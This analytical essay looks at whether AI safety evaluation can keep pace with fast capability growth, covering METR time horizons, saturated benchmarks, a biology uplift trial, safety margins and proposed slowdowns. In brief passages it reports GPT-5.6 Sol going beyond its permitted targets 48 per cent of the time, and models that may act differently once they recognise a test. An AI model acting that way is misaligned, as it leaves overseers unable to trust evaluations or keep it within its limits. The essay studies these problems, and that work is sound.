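The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. Still, changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent models scored higher. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling about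 every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that scales the times for all tasks equally changes the horizons but not the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

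The trend in METR's chart may not hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI are much shorter than those on the chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, the OpenAI horizons also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

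Naam is right about the level of ability, since agents with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks still failed more than half the time on OpenAI tasks that take an afternoon. But the same figures show rapid growth. Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. At the March success rate, the length of task agents could manage more than doubled in seven months.

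Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, and that systems still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80 or 95 per cent. This matters more to a company that wants to hand its accounts to an AI system than to someone assessing a hacking threat, because an attacker can try again.

AI may also be shortening the time between models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*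 that if each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time to check each model before it starts helping.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it. METR warned that its measure covers only tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change in growth since then.

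### How long hard tests last

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve in full. Both tests were very hard for AI when they appeared.

| Test | Released | What happened to it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, with the best score near 81 per cent | 18 |
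| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | The best score rose from about 5 to 98 per cent by September 2026 | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | The best score rose from under 1 per cent to 63 or 99.9 per cent by September 2026 | 5–6 |
| METR's second task set | January 2026 | METR called it unreliable for the best models in May 2026 | 3 |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, scored the same model on the same day at 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's working memory. At the lower score, the test still has some use. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath explain part of the rise in scores on that test from 5 to 98 per cent, but not most of it.

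Other parts of evaluation take longer than running these tests. METR says a time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could finish in a day if nothing broke, but typically takes at least one to two weeks. That would fit between releases two months apart, although METR left several models unmeasured because it had limited staff.

Building a harder test takes much longer. METR warned in May that its tasks could not measure the best models, and on 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer tasks. For the half year in between, METR had no reliable horizon for the models that mattered most, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It did manage to add longer tasks, although one of its researchers had doubted earlier in the year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure agents' true horizons through the end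 of 2026.

The next gap could be longer, because someone has to measure how long each task takes a person. If the best horizon is now 40 hours and grows tenfold a year, evaluators will need tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027, and tasks of 4,000 hours, or about two years of work, by late 2028. METR could pay many people to work on different tasks at once, but that would not shorten any single task. On this trend, timing people would become impractical within about two years. Evaluators would then have to rely on estimates of human time, as METR already does for most of its long tasks, or measure something else. If growth fell back to its average rate since 2019, the tasks needed in late 2027 would take under four weeks.

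### A laboratory trial and the models that overtook it

Evaluators can't hurry a test of how people learn a practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions for each participant.

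The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or made no difference.

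The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial results looked better for AI. In the group with models, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

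The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Participants had already received new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Three more models set records on METR's time horizon measure before publication: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Two days after publication, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, Lee notes, was twice that of GPT-5.2. These records were for software tasks, so they don't show how much the models had improved at helping in a laboratory.

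A company deciding in February whether to release a new model could not cite the trial as evidence that the model gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. But the result for the group without AI was still current, because new models do not change it. About one novice in 15 in that group completed the core tasks in eight weeks with ordinary internet search. Measuring how much a later model helps requires this baseline, which nobody had before.

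The baseline also makes the next trial easier to plan. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need about 317 people in each group, four times as many as in this trial.

Records of what went wrong are also useful. On the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and the people using them couldn't tell. An expert can check within days whether a new model still makes these mistakes. If the new model avoids them, a decision-maker has reason to stop relying on the 2025 result and add safeguards while someone runs another trial.

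### Different parts mature at different speeds

The pessimistic argument compares *m*, the years evaluation needs to mature, with *d*, the years until the decisions, but *m* differs for each part of evaluation. The software for a trial may be ready in weeks, the trial takes a summer, and learning whether its results predict real attacks could take decades.

Tools and reporting forms can mature within months. In February 2026 METR began assessing AI agents inside four companies with "no established template". Within months it had a working method, which it planned to use again late in the year. But any company could have withdrawn from the pilot without the public learning of it, which was a serious weakness. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators' working conditions also proved useful quickly. NPR reports that a disclosure based on the standard revealed that SecureBio had only four business days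 to test GPT-6 Astra for dangerous biological abilities before release. The standard says evaluators often need at least 20.

Validating tests and training staff will probably take a few years. METR's first two revisions of its time horizon tasks each took about ten months, and validation requires more than writing tasks. Evaluators have to compare scores with something outside the test, such as what novices achieve in a laboratory, then correct the test and compare again. If each round takes a year, three rounds would take three years. Training also takes time because evaluators learn by working on real evaluations, and there are few of them.

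Institutions, case law and a record of successful predictions will come slowly. Illinois's first mandatory audits are due in 2028, so no court can rule on a disputed one before then. A record of predictions could take even longer. To show that no more than one in 100 of the models they approve causes a serious incident, evaluators would need about 300 approved models without an incident, by the rule of three. Six companies that each released a model every two months would take more than eight years to produce that many. Even 300 might be too few, because related models often share the same faults.

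*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's early experience and states that developing and calibrating safety evaluations and standards "takes many years". Two years later, that still looks right for validated tests and institutions, though tools and reporting forms have developed faster.

How much evaluation can improve in time depends on *d*, and people disagree widely about *d*. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier and says that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years. In six months, evaluators could improve little beyond their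 tools and forms. In five years, they could validate many tests and train a much larger workforce, but their record of predictions would still be short.

### Borrowing methods from other fields

AI evaluators can borrow methods from other fields instead of spending decades inventing them. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2024 that measurement approaches from other disciplines could fill many of the gaps in AI evaluation. The biology trial took its random assignment, blinded judges and registered analysis plan from medicine, so its designers did not have to work out for themselves why each was necessary.

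Borrowing a method saves the time needed to invent one, but the trial still needed eight weeks in the laboratory and six months before publication. A drug is still the same molecule when its trial results appear, whereas most of the people an AI trial is meant to inform would by then be using a newer product.

Medicine also offers a partial solution to this problem in the platform trial, where researchers keep a control group going and add new treatments as they become available. AI evaluators could similarly keep a laboratory open and give each important new model to a fresh group of novices. That would cost more, but results could arrive within about three months of a model's release. But no other field has a ready-made method for testing a subject that recognises tests and may behave differently because of them.

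### Reform after incidents

Accidents have often pushed governments and companies to act, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did so quickly. OpenAI built a new test before releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that the work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, and grew faster after the attack.

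A test designed after an accident mainly checks for that accident. OpenAI built this test itself, and how much a score of zero shows depends on the number of attempts. If the score is zero after 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

The attack also did little to get evaluators the time they needed. SecureBio had four days with Astra after the attack, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this will continue until the law requires outside evaluations and says how extensive they must be, because the companies "have all the bargaining power". With the worst dangers, an incident that prompts change could also kill many people.

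### Adequate evidence and wide margins

Engineers often make safe decisions with imperfect knowledge by leaving a margin for error. French boiler makers used a safety factor of ten long before anyone could fully explain why boilers explode. An AI company could similarly add safeguards well before its measurements show that it needs them.

The size of the margin depends on how uncertain the measurement is and how fast the models improve. If a developer wants safeguards ready before a model's horizon reaches *T*, it should start work when the measured horizon reaches

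*T* / (*e* × 2^(*b*/*D*))

where *e* is the factor by which the measurement could be too low, *b* is the time needed to build the safeguards, and *D* is the doubling time. Suppose *T* is 160 hours, about a working month, and the safeguards take six months. With a possible error of 2.3 times and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the developer should start at about 22 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it could wait until 38. Astra, at about a working week, would be past both.

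Anthropic faces a choice of this kind. According to Rodriguez, it plans to have particular protections against theft, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, before AI doubles its rate of research progress. In August it said its models had not reached that point. METR later estimated the company's overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, a range that includes the threshold. A company that used a wide margin would have the protections ready as soon as the top of the range reached two.

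Wide safety margins cost money and delay products, so a company under pressure from competitors may argue for narrow ones. A margin also requires a quantity that can be multiplied. French engineers could make a boiler wall thicker, but nobody knows what it would mean to require a model to be ten times less deceptive than a test suggests, particularly if the model detected that it was being tested. A developer can still allow for that uncertainty by limiting what the model may do, for example by denying it access to important systems. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, but that it is hard to say at any given time whether they are enough.

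### Slowing development until measurement catches up

Companies could slow AI development instead of speeding up evaluation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for leading developers to do so voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. In November, Christiano went further and called for a pause until methods for aligning and securing AI are in a much better state, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

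If companies halved the pace of progress, a decision that was two years away would be four years away. Evaluators could use the extra two years to run several laboratory trials, validate some tests and train staff. The delay would help less with institutions and track records of prediction, which take longer to build. A slowdown also improves measurement only if people use the time to work on it, and evaluators can't fully test a model that nobody has built.

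A slowdown would also be hard to verify. Companies will be reluctant to slow down unless they can tell whether their competitors have, and governments would need to check as well. Training runs use a lot of computing power, which outsiders may be able to monitor, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. To estimate how fast one cooperative company was progressing, METR needed four researchers, 11 weeks and confidential data, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With that much uncertainty, a company that had promised to return to its old pace could be progressing 30 per cent faster without anyone being able to prove it.
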